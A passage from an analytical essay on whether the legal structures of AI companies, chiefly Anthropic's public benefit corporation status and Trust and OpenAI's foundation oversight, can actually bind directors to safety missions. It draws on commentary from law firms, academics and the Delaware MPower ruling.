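No attorney general has a role at Anthropic like the one two have at OpenAI. The Trust is not a charity, and Morley and colleagues do not mention any public official among those who can enforce it. Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke any corporation's charter for abusing its powers, but that remedy is too drastic for a dispute over one model. California could sue Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, for deceiving customers or creating a public nuisance. Such a case would concern the company's conduct,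 so the trustees could neglect the Trust's purpose for years without giving the state grounds to sue.

Anthropic has promised more disclosure than the law requires. In the foreword to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei writes that the company owes the public "an honest accounting" of its work. That is a moral commitment, since a PBC owes its benefit report only to stockholders. Anthropic also chose the five goals it is measured against in the report. Publication does make false statements riskier now that Anthropic is listed, because investors who lose money after relying on one can sue under securities law without owning $2 million of stock. But those suits would concern what Anthropic told the market, so a company that candidly disclosed a dangerous policy would have little to fear from them.

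### Whether the structures bind anyone

Law firms that wrote about the MPower ruling mostly emphasized the freedom it gives directors. Simmerman and colleagues concluded that informed and disinterested boards should have "significant protection and flexibility". Their firm, Wilson Sonsini, represents Anthropic, but lawyers at other firms read the ruling similarly. Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote that directors "can and must" balance stockholders' interests with other interests. Directors' power to do this is now well established, but their duty to do it has much less force because the people it is meant to protect cannot sue.

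Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, worry that mission guardians have too much power. Their 2026 paper calls these guardians "agents without principals". According to Fortune, Fried thinks OpenAI's conversion into a PBC did not solve the underlying problem. Their criticism makes sense only if guardians can really override investors, so in a way Fried and Reiter take these structures more seriously than many safety advocates do.

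Others doubt that the structures will hold under pressure. Lévesque, the law professor who wrote the AI Now Institute's report, argues that leading AI companies choose money over mission whatever their legal form. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that "the real test" comes when the public benefit becomes costly. She also pointed to self-deception, since people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe their work is good for humanity. A director who believes this can approve almost any launch without feeling they have abandoned the mission, and under the safe harbor a court would rarely question the decision.

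There is very little evidence to decide between these views. Few PBCs are publicly traded, and those that are, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic. The MPower case involved a lender that was short of cash. No Delaware court has yet reviewed a PBC board that gave up a large profit for its public benefit, or one that took the profit and harmed the public.

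The lawyers and the skeptics are also partly answering different questions. The lawyers are right that a board may refuse profit, but hardly anyone can force it to, as the skeptics point out. In the podcast *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), Kevin Frazier and the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita discuss what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. For Anthropic, that depends mostly on who chooses the directors and what those directors want, because the courts will protect a wide range of board decisions.

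Kreps suggested that the conflict could arise if Chinese competitors offer models that answer dangerous questions and American companies then reconsider their own limits. An investor with 24,097 shares could sue Anthropic's directors for keeping the limits and losing customers, and a stockholder who cared about safety could sue them for loosening the limits to win customers back, but both would probably lose. At OpenAI, directors who loosened the limits for revenue would break the mission-only rule, and the Foundation's directors would have to explain to two attorneys general why they had allowed it.
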